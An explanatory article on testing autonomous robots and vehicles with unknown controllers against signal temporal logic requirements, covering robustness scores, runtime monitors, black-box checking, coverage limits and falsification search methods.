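# Testing autonomous systems against temporal-logic requirements when the controller is unknown

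## What does it mean to require that a robot reach a goal and avoid obstacles?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. Engineers use it to specify what an autonomous system, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car, must do over a whole journey rather than at a single moment. To test a system against such a requirement, they let it act, record what happens, and compute from the record whether the requirement held. They don't need to know how the system makes its decisions, so researchers use this method on machines whose controllers they cannot inspect, and on machines with neural networks they can inspect but cannot understand.

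The most familiar requirement of this kind, called a reach-avoid requirement, is that a robot get from one place to another without hitting anything. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a mixture of two ideas from computer science: liveness, informally that something good eventually happens, and safety, that nothing bad ever happens. Anyone who writes the requirement as a formula also has to decide what the English sentence leaves open, including how close the robot may come to an obstacle, how long it may take, and whether a collision counts if it comes after the robot has arrived.

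### The closed loop, and how much of it a tester knows

A controller is the part of an autonomous system that turns observations into actions. When the controller has come out of machine learning, researchers usually call it a policy. Its actions move the machine, the movement changes what the sensors pick up, and the new observations lead to the next action. Engineers call this circle a closed loop. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, their proposal for how a regulator could assess a robot from the outside, write the loop as

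x(t+1) = f( x(t), π(x(t)) ).

Here x(t) is the state at step t, including the robot's position and speed and the positions of the obstacles. The policy π picks an action from the state. The dynamics f, meaning the physics of the machine and its surroundings, turn the state and the action into the next state. Applying the equation repeatedly from x(0) gives the sequence x(0), x(1), ..., x(T), called a run or trace.

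The equation simplifies the conditions in a real corridor. A real controller gets information about the state only through its sensors, and the surroundings introduce disturbances. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) include sensor noise and the behaviour of other drivers and pedestrians among these disturbances. The policy itself can also be random. Sakano and colleagues ran a trained policy 100 times on the same track of a racing game, without changing the scene, and got a different series of actions each time.

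The methods a tester can use depend on how much of the loop the tester knows. With full access (a "white box"), the tester has both f and π in a form that can be analyzed mathematically, and can try to prove properties that hold for every run. One method is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system could reach. Another is to find a certificate, a function of the state that satisfies inequalities guaranteeing that the system stays well behaved within some region.

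Testers often have less access than this. A hospital that buys a delivery robot may have good equations for the wheels and motors but not know what the supplier's software does with the camera image. It knows f but not π, and it can run the sealed controller in a simulator and choose the situations it meets. A tester with still less access has only recordings of the machine's behaviour and knows neither its physics nor its software. People sometimes call the intermediate cases "grey box", but usage varies, and Sakano and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the control functions themselves.

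Sakano and colleagues call a system a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A neural network can therefore be a black box even when its weights, the numbers that fix what it computes, are known. The experiments fall under the second half of the definition, because Sakano and colleagues trained the policies themselves, with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and then treated them as black boxes.

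Anyone who has the network's weights can calculate what it will do for a given observation. But the requirement covers every sequence of observations the robot might meet during its journey. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 300 decisions in 30 seconds, and each decision changes the input to the next. Methods that prove properties of all such sequences typically assume a discrete model of manageable size. According to Sakano and colleagues, these methods do not scale well to learned controllers, and simplifying a high-dimensional continuous system enough to use them loses too much important detail.

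Sogokon and colleagues point to two further difficulties. First, tools cannot in practice compute the reachable states of a continuous system exactly, so they compute a larger set, and a proof can then fail because of states the robot would never enter. Second, a neural component usually lacks a specification of its own. The hospital can write a formula for the robot's journey, but it has none for what the network should output on a particular camera image. Proofs are still possible in some cases. Sogokon and colleagues name tools that handle reach-avoid problems over a bounded time, some of them for non-linear dynamics, and these may well be able to handle a small network in a simple machine. Whether a network counts as a black box therefore depends partly on its size and on the tools available.

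### Always, eventually and until

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed using temporal reasoning to prove programs correct, including operating systems, which ideally never halt. Pnueli modelled an execution as a sequence of states and noted in passing that programs for driving robots fit the same scheme. His paper dealt with invariance, meaning that something holds in every state of every execution, and eventuality, meaning that whenever one thing happens, another follows sooner or later, as when an operating system grants a request.

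Linear temporal logic (LTL) works on sequences of this kind. Its formulas start from propositions that are true or false in each state. For a robot, let *clear* mean "far enough from every obstacle" and *arrived* mean "at the goal". The ordinary words *not*, *and* and *or* combine propositions, and temporal operators carry them along the sequence. If φ and ψ are any two formulas, then at position i of a run:

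- *always φ* holds if φ holds at i and at every later position;
- *eventually φ* holds if φ holds at i or at some later position;
- *φ until ψ* holds if ψ holds at some position j, no earlier than i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position. Of the three operators, only *until* is necessary, since *eventually φ* is the same as *true until φ*, and *always φ* is the same as *not eventually not φ*. Pnueli's original paper did not include *until*. *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (1980) introduced it after an analysis of responsiveness and fairness had shown that it was needed.

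LTL can express the order of events but not how much time passes between them, so "eventually arrived" is true however long the robot takes. Pnueli deliberately set aside the question of whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. LTL also has no physical quantities, so somebody has to decide beforehand which distances make *clear* true. In 2004 Maler and Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical conditions to a logic whose operators have time bounds. In one of their examples, a signal x must stay below 6 in absolute value throughout. Whenever a trigger rises, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

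An STL formula starts from inequalities h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where h is some function of the recorded signals. The rest of the grammar is short, as Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set it out. A formula is either *true*, or one of these inequalities, or *not φ*, or *φ and ψ*, or *φ until(a..b) ψ*, where a and b mark the earliest and latest time, counted from now, at which ψ may come true. *Eventually(a..b)* and *always(a..b)* follow from *until* exactly as before. (Most papers write G for always and F for eventually, with the bounds as a subscript.)

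The time bounds in a formula apply exactly. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the running example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 during the first 20 seconds, written *always(0..20) (speed ≤ 120)*. With full throttle at the start and none later, the car peaks at 119.6 within those 20 seconds and exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, so the run satisfies the formula.

### The delivery robot

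Take a delivery robot with the following requirement: for 30 seconds it keeps at least 0.5 m from obstacles, and within that time it comes within 0.2 m of its goal. Two signals are enough to check it. Let d be the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle and g its distance to the goal, both in metres. In STL the requirement is

*always(0..30) (d ≥ 0.5) and eventually(0..30) (g ≤ 0.2).*

Many people would write this instead:

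*(d ≥ 0.5) until(0..30) (g ≤ 0.2).*

Suppose the robot stays well clear of every obstacle until it reaches the goal after 20 seconds, then drives into a shelf at 30 seconds. The *until* formula holds on this run because the robot was clear up to the moment it arrived. The formula that joins *always* and *eventually* fails because the clearance fell to zero within the 30 seconds. Any run that satisfies the joined formula also satisfies the *until* formula, so the joined formula is stricter.

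The joined formula and the *until* formula are easy to confuse. Sogokon and colleagues write the reach-avoid requirement in the joined form, but then explain it as avoiding certain states on the way to the goal, which is the *until* reading. The delivery robot's requirement includes the words "for 30 seconds", so the joined formula is the right one. *Until* would suit a robot that a porter picks up on arrival and stacks against the others.

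Neither formula requires the robot to stay at the goal. A robot that crosses the edge of the goal circle in time and drives on has still met the deadline. To require a stay of five seconds, one nests the operators, as in *eventually(0..25) always(0..5) (g ≤ 0.2)*. Some requirements cannot be written as a formula of this kind. For example, a single run cannot show whether the robot took the shortest safe route, because the answer depends on the other routes it might have taken. Sogokon and colleagues give this as an example of a hyperproperty, a property that one can check only by comparing runs.

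### Robustness: by how much did the run pass or fail?

A true-or-false verdict doesn't show how close a signal came to the opposite verdict. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) begins with two signals and the requirement that if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals satisfy the requirement, but one does so only barely, and a little noise makes that signal violate it. Fainekos and Pappas therefore defined a number, the robustness, whose sign gives the verdict and whose size gives a margin. Their definition is for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. In 2010, Donzé and Maler extended the idea to real-valued signals and STL, with variants that measure the margin in time as well as in space.

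The calculation follows the structure of the formula from the inside out. At time t:

- The robustness of an inequality h ≥ 0 is the value of h. So d ≥ 0.5 has robustness d − 0.5, and g ≤ 0.2 has robustness 0.2 − g.
- For *not φ*, change the sign.
- For *φ and ψ*, take the smaller of the two values; for *φ or ψ*, the larger.
- For *always(a..b) φ*, take the lowest value that φ has between t + a and t + b.
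- For *eventually(a..b) φ*, take the highest.
- For *φ until(a..b) ψ*, consider each possible moment of arrival t′ between t + a and t + b. Find the value of ψ at t′ and the lowest value of φ from t to t′, and keep the smaller of these two. The robustness is the highest number that any t′ yields.

In continuous time "lowest" and "highest" become infimum and supremum. The robustness of a whole run is the value at time 0. For the delivery robot the rules boil down to

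robustness = min( lowest value of d − 0.5, highest value of 0.2 − g ).

The table works this out for four invented runs, each with only four samples so that the arithmetic stays visible. Distances are in metres.

| Run | d at 0, 10, 20, 30 s | g at 0, 10, 20, 30 s | Lowest d − 0.5 | Highest 0.2 − g | Robustness, joined formula | Robustness, *until* formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 | 8.0, 4.5, 1.2, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
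| Close pass | 2.0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.8 | 8.0, 4.3, 1.0, 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Short stop | 2.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 | 8.0, 4.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Late crash | 2.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.0 | 8.0, 3.9, 0.1, 1.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

On the clean run, the robot stays at least 0.6 m from every obstacle and ends 0.05 m from its goal. That leaves margins of 0.1 m on clearance and 0.15 m on arrival, and the result is the smaller margin, 0.1 m. The close pass differs only in that the robot comes within 0.4 m of an obstacle, which is 0.1 m too close. On the short stop, the robot halts 1 m from the goal, 0.8 m outside the circle, and its large clearance doesn't change the result. On the late crash, the run with the shelf, the best arrival time for the *until* formula is 20 seconds. The goal margin is then 0.1 m and the worst clearance margin so far is 0.2 m, so the value is 0.1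 m and the run passes.

Definitions of *until* vary slightly. The rule above, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, includes the moment of arrival among the times when the robot must be clear of obstacles. Fainekos and Pappas exclude both the starting moment and the moment of arrival. The difference rarely matters when distances change smoothly, but it can matter in a sampled log. If the clearance first drops to 0.4 m in the same sample in which the robot arrives, the run fails under the first definition and passes under the second.

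Fainekos and Pappas proved that a signal gets the same verdict as the recorded one if the distance between them is always less than the size of the recorded signal's robustness. Moving the robot by some distance changes neither d nor g by more than that distance. The clean run has a robustness of 0.1, so with the obstacles and goal where they were, the robot could have been anywhere less than 10 cm from its recorded position at each instant and still have passed. This guarantee covers paths near the recorded one but doesn't predict what the controller would do on another run.

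The guarantee also covers only the logged samples. If samples are ten seconds apart, a robot could hit a shelf and back away without the collision appearing in the log. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a result from samples carries over to the continuous signal. The main condition is that the signal cannot stray further between samples than the computed margin. A robot that moves at no more than 1 m/s and is sampled every tenth of a second is never more than 5 cm from its position at the nearest sample, which is well within the margin of the clean run.

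The number can understate the true margin, though this error is at least on the cautious side. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal sits at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the true margin is 2, but the rules give 1 because they measure the distance to the edge of each range separately. When the number is exactly zero, Fainekos and Pappas's definition leaves the verdict undecided, because a signal on the edge of a region has a distance of zero whether or not the edge belongs to the region.

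Robustness measures distance from the threshold, not harm, so a lower score does not necessarily mean a worse failure. The short stop scores −0.8 and the close pass −0.1, although most people would prefer an undelivered parcel to a robot that brushes past a patient. Sakano and colleagues note that robustness is not calibrated across formulas, and they compare values only within one rule. The same caution applies within a single formula when its parts measure different things. If the delivery robot's requirement also included a speed limit, the minimum would compare metres with metres per second.

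### Verification, validation, testing and falsification

Verification, in the strict sense, means showing that a system meets its stated requirement on every run it could produce, and this is what verifying the delivery robot would take. Testing means producing some runs and evaluating the requirement on each. Falsification is testing that aims only to find a run that violates the requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues define it as the search for a starting state and an input signal that make the simulated system violate the formula. In their car example, full throttle throughout takes the speed to 120.2 at 20 seconds. The robustness is then about −0.2, so the run is a counterexample. One counterexample refutes the claim that the system always meets the requirement, but failing to find one does not establish the claim. Robustness helps the search by giving the tester a quantity to minimise.

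"Validation" can mean two things. In one sense, it means showing that the system, or the requirement itself, serves its intended purpose. A delivery robot could satisfy its formula on every run and still serve its purpose badly if half a metre is too little room for someone on crutches. Checking the robot against the formula would not reveal this. In the other sense, validation is a kind of testing against a requirement that everybody takes as given. Corso and Kochenderfer use "safety validation" to mean searching in simulation for failures of an autonomous vehicle, which is close to what others call falsification.

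Sakano and colleagues define both words differently again. They use "verification" to mean scoring recorded runs against STL formulas, and "validation" to mean a trial on a physical robot. They acknowledge that their verification evaluates only the behaviour their sampling exercised, and they leave coverage of rare events to others. Under the stricter usage this is testing, since a policy they call "verified" is one that did well on the recorded runs.

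## Why can finite testing not prove the requirement for an unknown controller?

A tester who wants to prove that the delivery robot always meets its requirement faces two problems. Every recorded run ends, and some requirements depend on what the robot would have done next. The tester has also tried only some of the situations the robot could meet. A deadline in the formula solves the first problem but not the second. To rule out failures in untried situations, the tester has to assume something about the controller that test runs cannot confirm.

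### What one run can settle

When requirements have no deadlines, a single collision refutes "always stay clear of obstacles", but no recording proves it, because the robot might hit something after the recording ends. An arrival proves "eventually arrive", but no amount of waiting refutes it, because the robot might still arrive later. The table applies the same reasoning to some combinations.

| Requirement | Can a finite run prove it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
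|---|---|---|
| *always clear* | No | Yes, by one loss of clearance |
| *eventually arrived* | Yes, on arrival | No |
| *clear until arrived* | Yes, on arrival | Only by a loss of clearance before arrival |
| *always clear and eventually arrived* | No | Only by a loss of clearance |
| *always eventually at the charger* (the robot keeps coming back, forever) | No | No |
| Whenever a porter calls, the robot arrives within 30 s | No | Yes, by one missed deadline |
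| *always(0..30) clear and eventually(0..30) arrived* | Yes, at 30 s | Yes, at 30 s at the latest |

In the strict sense, a property is a safety property if every violation can be detected from a finite part of the run. "Arrive within 30 seconds" is therefore a safety property, although it sounds like a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. If the robot hasn't arrived after 30 seconds, nothing it does later can satisfy the requirement.

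A program that monitors a run often can't give a reliable yes or no while the run is still going. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore gave LTL formulas three possible verdicts on a finite run. The verdict is true if every infinite continuation of the run satisfies the formula, false if no continuation does, and otherwise inconclusive. One of their examples is the rule that a program may not start a thread before it has finished initialising. The verdict becomes permanently false if a thread starts too early, and permanently true if initialisation finishes first. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive because the program can still break the rule.

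The same definition applies to the invented runs of the delivery robot. On the late crash, the *until* formula becomes true on arrival at 20 seconds and stays true, while the joined formula is still undecided at 20 seconds and becomes false at 30. On the close pass, both formulas are false from 10 seconds on. The short stop stays undecided up to the deadline, even though the robot is no nearer its goal at 30 seconds than it was at 20. The definition allows any continuation that can be written down, even one no robot could carry out, so the verdict is still "not yet known" when the robot has a metre to go and a hundredth of a second left, unless the monitor includes the robot's top speed.

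To build a monitor, Bauer and colleagues translate the formula and its negation into two automata, each of which accepts exactly the infinite runs that satisfy its formula. They then mark the states from which an accepting continuation exists. The verdict is false if the formula's automaton cannot be in a marked state after the run so far, and true if the negation's automaton cannot be in one. The monitor gives its verdict as early as the definition allows. In the worst case, its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for 54 formulas from a public collection of specifications, the monitors had about as many states as the formulas had symbols.

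Of the 97 usable LTL formulas in the collection, 43 (44 according to a later passage in the same article) had a monitor with a single state, which would have output "not yet known" forever. The requirement about the charger has this form. So for nearly half of these formulas, which came from real applications, no finite run could have produced a verdict either way.

A monitor that can reach a verdict may still never do so. Take the requirement *always clear and eventually arrived*, with no deadline, and two robots that both stay clear forever. One arrives, and the other circles forever without arriving. The monitor outputs "not yet known" at every step of both runs, although the first run satisfies the formula and the second violates it. If the requirement were a pure safety property, an endless series of "not yet known" would mean that the run satisfied the requirement. Bauer and colleagues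 use a different formula to show that this inference fails in general.

The circling robot may not be stuck. A deterministic system that returns to exactly the same state and receives the same inputs will go round forever, but as Bauer and colleagues point out, a recording usually contains only a few variables of interest. The robot may be back at the same spot at the same speed while a counter in its software has gone up by one, and at a count of fifty it may try another corridor. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) shows that a known limit on the number of internal states would resolve this uncertainty. If the whole system has at most n internal states and goes round the same circuit more than n times, some internal state must have recurred at the same point of the circuit, so the loop can go on forever. Without a known n, a tester who has watched r rounds can conclude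 only that the robot is stuck or that the system has more than r states.

### The combination lock

When a requirement has a deadline, a finite test can settle whether a single run meets it. If the deadline is 30 seconds, the delivery robot has passed or failed by then. However, that result doesn't show whether the robot would have passed if a trolley had stood somewhere else.

It is easiest to see how many runs would be enough for machines with finitely many states and inputs. Peled and colleagues studied how to check a temporal-logic property of such a machine without seeing inside it, a problem they named black-box checking. They assume that the machine is deterministic and that the tester knows the possible inputs, can always reset the machine to its starting state, and knows an upper bound n on the number of states.

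Suppose a controller receives one of four inputs at each step: an obstacle to the left, to the right, straight ahead, or none. It fails only after one particular series of ten inputs. Each correct input takes it one state closer to failure, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. Automata theorists call this machine a combination lock. There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible series. A tester who has tried all but one still cannot distinguish a controller that never fails from one that fails on the remaining series, because both would have responded identically in every test. If each series took a 30-second run, trying them all would take 364 days. If the failure required eleven inputs instead of ten, trying every series would take four years.

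Peled and colleagues turned this argument into a lower bound. In the worst case, any deterministic testing strategy needs a number of inputs that grows like p^(n−1), where p is the number of different inputs and n is the number of states. The lock has p = 4 and n = 11. Exhaustive testing can amount to a proof when the tester knows an upper bound on the number of states. In a machine with at most 11 states, any reachable failure state can be reached without visiting a state twice, and therefore in at most ten steps. A tester who knew that the controller had no more than 11 states could try every series of ten inputs and be certain whether it can reach a failure state.

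The tester of a sealed controller has no such knowledge. Storing a single 32-bit number is enough to give software more than four billion possible states. Peled and colleagues reply that most of a large system may be irrelevant to the property being tested, so n need only reflect the part of its logic that matters. This is reasonable for a telephone exchange whose designers can estimate that part, but a hospital that has bought a sealed robot would have to guess.

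Peled and colleagues stress that combination locks are extreme cases. They prove that if a machine is drawn at random, with the next state and output chosen uniformly for each state and input, a test of polynomial length almost always finds an error that is present. This is encouraging for finding bugs, though nobody designs or trains a controller by drawing its transitions at random. It doesn't help with proof, because being certain that an apparently correct machine has no hidden lock still requires a test of exponential length.

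### Learning the machine while testing it

Trying every series blindly makes no use of the answers to earlier tests. Peled and colleagues therefore adapted an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an unknown finite machine from its responses. Their procedure starts with a trivial model of the system and repeats three steps:

1. Check the current model against the requirement by model checking, a computation that covers all of the model's runs.
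2. If the model has a violating run, try the same inputs on the real system. A violation there is a genuine counterexample. If the system behaves differently, the model is wrong, and the algorithm uses the difference to build a larger one.
3. If the model has no violating run, test whether the real system behaves like the model. Any difference again leads to a larger model. If there is none, declare that the system meets the requirement.

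The declaration in step 3 is only as reliable as the test behind it. Vasilevskii and Chow independently devised the classic test method, now called the W-method, in the 1970s. Each test begins with inputs that bring the machine to a particular state of the model. The middle inputs vary between tests so that the whole set covers every input sequence up to a certain length. The final inputs reveal which state the machine has reached. The resulting test suite is complete. In the basic case, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains, this means that any black box that passes and has no more states than the model gives the same outputs as the model on every one of the infinitely many input sequences.

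That is an impressive guarantee for a finite number of tests, but the condition about the number of states does much of the work. If the real system may have e states more than the model, the middle part of each test has to be long enough to open any combination lock built from those extra states. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests then grows like s² · p^(e+1), where s is the number of states in the model. For a model with 20 states and four inputs, leaving out constant factors, this gives

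- 1,600 tests for no extra states,
- 1,638,400 for five,
- 1,677,721,600 for ten.

The number e measures the tester's uncertainty about the black box, and the tests don't reduce it. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) calls the field's long interest in such suites somewhat surprising, since there is typically no sensible way to limit a black box to a small number of states. Hennie had already noticed the exponential growth in 1964. A tester without a bound can still run the procedure for as long as time permits. If it finds no violation of a safety property, Peled and colleagues conclude that either the system is correct or both the system and its smallest counterexample exceed a size that depends on the time spent.

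In a recent experiment, black-box checking saved much more effort in finding bugs than in proving their absence. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared it with learning the full model before checking any requirements, using 77 models that earlier researchers had learned from real network protocols and industrial controllers. To find the 118 violations in systems that could be learned completely, black-box checking needed on average 3% as many queries. Finishing the whole job on systems that satisfied at least one of their requirements took on average 92% as much effort, because a requirement that holds gives the tester no reason to stop early.

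Even the 92% figure leaves out the hardest part, which is knowing when the learned model is correct. Pellen and colleagues simulated systems whose models they already had, so they could end an experiment as soon as it was. A tester with a real black box cannot tell when to stop. Pellen and colleagues skipped the final round of tests for this reason, saying its length would have been arbitrary. They also left out liveness properties, because the original procedure needs a bound on the number of states to be sound for them. These limits don't weaken the method as a way to search for failures, and some of the falsification tools in the next section also learn automata. Unlike a robot that steers by camera, however, the systems in the experiment had discrete inputs and averaged between about 8 and 433 states, depending on the case study.

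### Covering a continuous space

Distances, speeds and starting positions vary continuously, so even one uncertain quantity gives infinitely many situations to test. A finite number of tests can cover them only if the tester can also infer something about nearby situations from each result. Robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies the requirement, makes this possible in principle. If a run passes by a wide margin, and small changes in the situation can change the margin only slightly, then nearby situations must pass as well.

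Suppose the tester describes a situation by k parameters, such as the position of a trolley and the walking speed of a porter, and scales each of them to run from 0 to 1. Let ρ(u) be the robustness of the run in situation u. The assumption the tester needs, known as a Lipschitz condition, is that for any two situations u and v

|ρ(u) − ρ(v)| ≤ L · (largest difference between u and v in any one parameter).

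The tester can divide the parameter space into cells of side 0.2 and test the centre of each. Every point in a cell is within 0.1 of the centre in each parameter, so the robustness anywhere in the cell is at least ρ(centre) − 0.1L. If L is 0.8 m and the run at the centre has the same robustness as the clean run, 0.1 m, then every situation in the cell passes by at least 0.02 m. If the centre of every cell passes by more than 0.08 m, the tester has proved the requirement for the whole parameter space.

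With two parameters there are 5² = 25 cells, and 25 runs of 30 seconds take twelve and a half minutes. With ten parameters there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 cells, and the runs take more than nine years. A faster simulator or a thousand computers would shorten this, but each further parameter multiplies the number of runs by five. The number of runs also depends heavily on L. If L were 2 m instead of 0.8 m, a margin of 0.1 m at the centre would cover only cells of side less than 0.1. The tester would need at least 11 cells along each axis, or 121 tests for two parameters and about 26 billion for ten.

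The calculation is sound, but its value depends on knowing L, and an unknown controller rarely supplies it. Part of the chain is secure. Fainekos and Pappas's theorem already limits how much the robustness can change when the recorded signals change. What is missing is a limit on how much the signals change when the situation does, and that depends on the controller. A robot heading for a trolley in the middle of a corridor may pass it on the left. If someone moves the trolley a millimetre to the left, the robot may choose the right, where a patient is standing. The robustness then jumps, and no finite L fits. (The minimum and maximum in the definition of robustness produce kinks but not jumps.)

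Even without a jump, the closed loop can magnify small differences. If each decision enlarges the difference between two runs by 2%, the difference is about 380 times as large after 300 decisions. A random policy can also act differently on two visits to the same situation, as Sakano and colleagues' racing policy did. A single test of such a policy can't prove the requirement even for the conditions tested.

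The steepest change observed in the tests gives only a lower bound on L, because the controller might change its behaviour abruptly between two tested points. An upper bound therefore requires an assumption, much as testing a finite machine requires a bound on the number of states. Search methods often make such assumptions. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, observe that the assumptions behind Bayesian optimisation, which models robustness as a function of the test input, are often chosen to simplify computation and are not based on knowledge of the system. A bad assumption wastes simulations in a search for failures, but it could hide a collision if it is used to claim that the tests cover the whole space.

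The parameters may also leave out something that matters. If nobody had made wetness a parameter, the ten-parameter proof would cover every trolley position and walking speed, but not a wet floor. Elimelech and colleagues note that most falsification methods assume the inputs are a few numbers within fixed ranges. They consider this a poor fit for a system that observes its surroundings through a camera, because what the camera shows depends on where the system has already gone. They instead treat a whole environment as the test input, which suits such systems much better but makes the space to cover even larger.

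### What access to the internals would add

A tester who has the equations of the machine and the controller can reason about sets of runs at once. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) describes a program that does this in the favourable case of a linear system. Given the system, a set of starting states, a set of possible disturbances and an STL formula, the program either proves that every resulting run satisfies the formula or returns a run that violates it. Sampling runs from a black box cannot prove that every run satisfies the formula, however many runs are sampled.

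Like other reachability tools, the program has to use a set somewhat larger than the true reachable set. An earlier method checked whether this entire set satisfied each inequality in the formula, and it could reject a correct system by combining pieces of different runs into a path that no single run follows. Kochdumper and Bak track which starting states and disturbances lead to which reachable states, and refine the calculation until they get an answer. They guarantee an answer in finite time only for decidable problem instances.

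The restriction matters because the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always finish with the correct answer. Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoid this by sampling the signals at fixed steps and assuming that no signal changes between steps. An ordinary model checker can then decide the formula, and they use one on a 33-node model of the heart. They also argue that sampling at no less than twice a signal's highest frequency justifies the assumption. This seems too optimistic for requirements about thresholds. A sine wave that peaks at 1 can show no value above 0.71 when sampled four times per cycle, so it would appear to stay within a limit of 0.9 when it actually exceeds it.

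A barrier certificate avoids computing reachable states altogether. It is a function B of the state that is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every forbidden one. If the system can never get from a state where B is at most zero to one where it is positive, then it can never enter a forbidden state. For a delivery robot among stationary obstacles one might try

B = v²/(2a) + 0.5 − d,

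where v is the speed, a the deceleration under full braking, and d the distance to the nearest obstacle. The first term is the stopping distance. With a speed of 1 m/s and a deceleration of 1 m/s², B is at most zero as long as the robot is at least 1 m from the obstacle. Full braking keeps B from rising, so the certificate is valid if the controller brakes fully whenever B reaches zero. Somebody then has to show that the controller really does this in every such state, and for a sealed controller that is the original problem over again. The certificate also covers only the clearance. A robot that never leaves its starting place satisfies it perfectly, and proving arrival needs a separate argument. If the search for a certificate fails, that doesn't show that the robot is unsafe.

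Neural-network verification can supply part of the proof that finite testing cannot. Given the weights, a verification tool may be able to prove that the network's output stays within certain limits for all inputs in some small range, for example that it always brakes. But such a proof covers only a single decision, and Elimelech and colleagues consider verifying a network in isolation inadequate for requirements on the closed loop. They acknowledge recent progress in analysing the whole loop for networks with a known and convenient architecture or with few inputs.

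*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers have proved properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for these techniques. That leaves black-box methods, which the survey says often aim to find failures quickly rather than achieve complete coverage, since complete coverage could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples.

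## How are failing runs searched for?

To falsify a requirement, the tester searches for the input that minimizes robustness and stops at the first value below zero. Nearly all search methods share this basic loop and differ mainly in what information from earlier runs they use to choose the next one.

### The loop, step by step

The speed limit from the first section, under which a simulated car must not exceed 120 in its first 20 seconds, is a standard exercise in the field and goes by the name AT1. The car has an automatic gearbox and starts from rest. Its inputs are a throttle position between 0 and 100 and a brake value between 0 and 325, both of which can change during the run. A search then goes like this:

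1. Describe the input by a fixed list of numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven throttle values and three brake values, evenly spaced over 50 seconds, and join them with smooth curves. Each input is then a point in a ten-dimensional box. For the delivery robot, the numbers might be the position of a trolley and the walking speed of a porter.
2. Simulate the car with this input and record its speed.
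3. Compute the robustness, which for AT1 is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.
4. If the robustness is negative, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise use the results so far to choose another input, and go back to step 2 until the budget of simulations runs out.

In this description, the near miss from the first section has full throttle at the first three control points and zeros everywhere else. The third control point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle is already falling when the 20 seconds end. Raising the other four throttle values to 100 turns the near miss into the counterexample.

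Even full throttle exceeds the limit by only 0.2. The failing inputs are therefore in a small corner of the box, where the throttle stays close to its maximum and the brake close to zero for the whole 20 seconds.

The choice in step 1 limits which failures the search can find. One of the tools below allows only three throttle values (0, 50 and 100) and two brake values, which it can change every two seconds. Full throttle without braking is one of its six options, so the tool is well suited to AT1. It could not find a failure that required a steady throttle of 35.

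### What each method takes from a run

Uniform random sampling takes nothing from a run except the verdict. Each new input is independent of the earlier ones.

Simulated annealing keeps one input and its robustness. It changes the input at random and simulates the system on the new input. If the robustness falls, the search moves to the new input. If it rises by Δ, the search still moves there with probability exp(−βΔ). The tester usually increases β as the search goes on. A change that raises the robustness by 1 has a 37% chance of acceptance when β = 1 and a chance below 1% when β = 5. Accepting some increases early on helps the search leave inputs that have lower robustness than all their neighbours but still pass.

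Bayesian optimisation uses the results of all previous runs to choose the next input. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of untried inputs and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It then tests an input whose predicted robustness is low or whose prediction is uncertain. This makes sense when each simulation takes a lot of computation, but Corso and colleagues note that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many dimensions and many samples.

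Other methods use recorded input and output signals to learn a surrogate model, a copy of the system itself that is faster to run. The tool ARIsTEO searches the copy for a failing input, then tries that input on the real simulator. If the real system passes, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the copy. FReaK learns a linear copy in transformed variables and computes which states the copy can reach. FalCAuN learns an automaton, much as in black-box checking. These methods may get more information from each simulation than Bayesian optimisation does, because they can use the whole output signal rather than a single number. If the copy is poor, however, many of its predicted failures will be false alarms.

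Tree search builds inputs piece by piece. A rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) picks a random target state, finds the closest state that any run has reached, and continues from there with a new disturbance. Monte Carlo tree search keeps a score for each choice it has tried and returns more often to those with better scores. Both methods reuse the shared beginnings of runs, so the simulator has to return to an earlier state or replay a run exactly, which Corso and colleagues say can be difficult.

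In reinforcement learning, the tester trains an opponent for the controller. The opponent is a policy that picks the next disturbance based on the current state, and the tester updates it using each run. This method works well for long runs and random environments. According to Corso and colleagues, it can also need many simulations, and its training is sometimes brittle.
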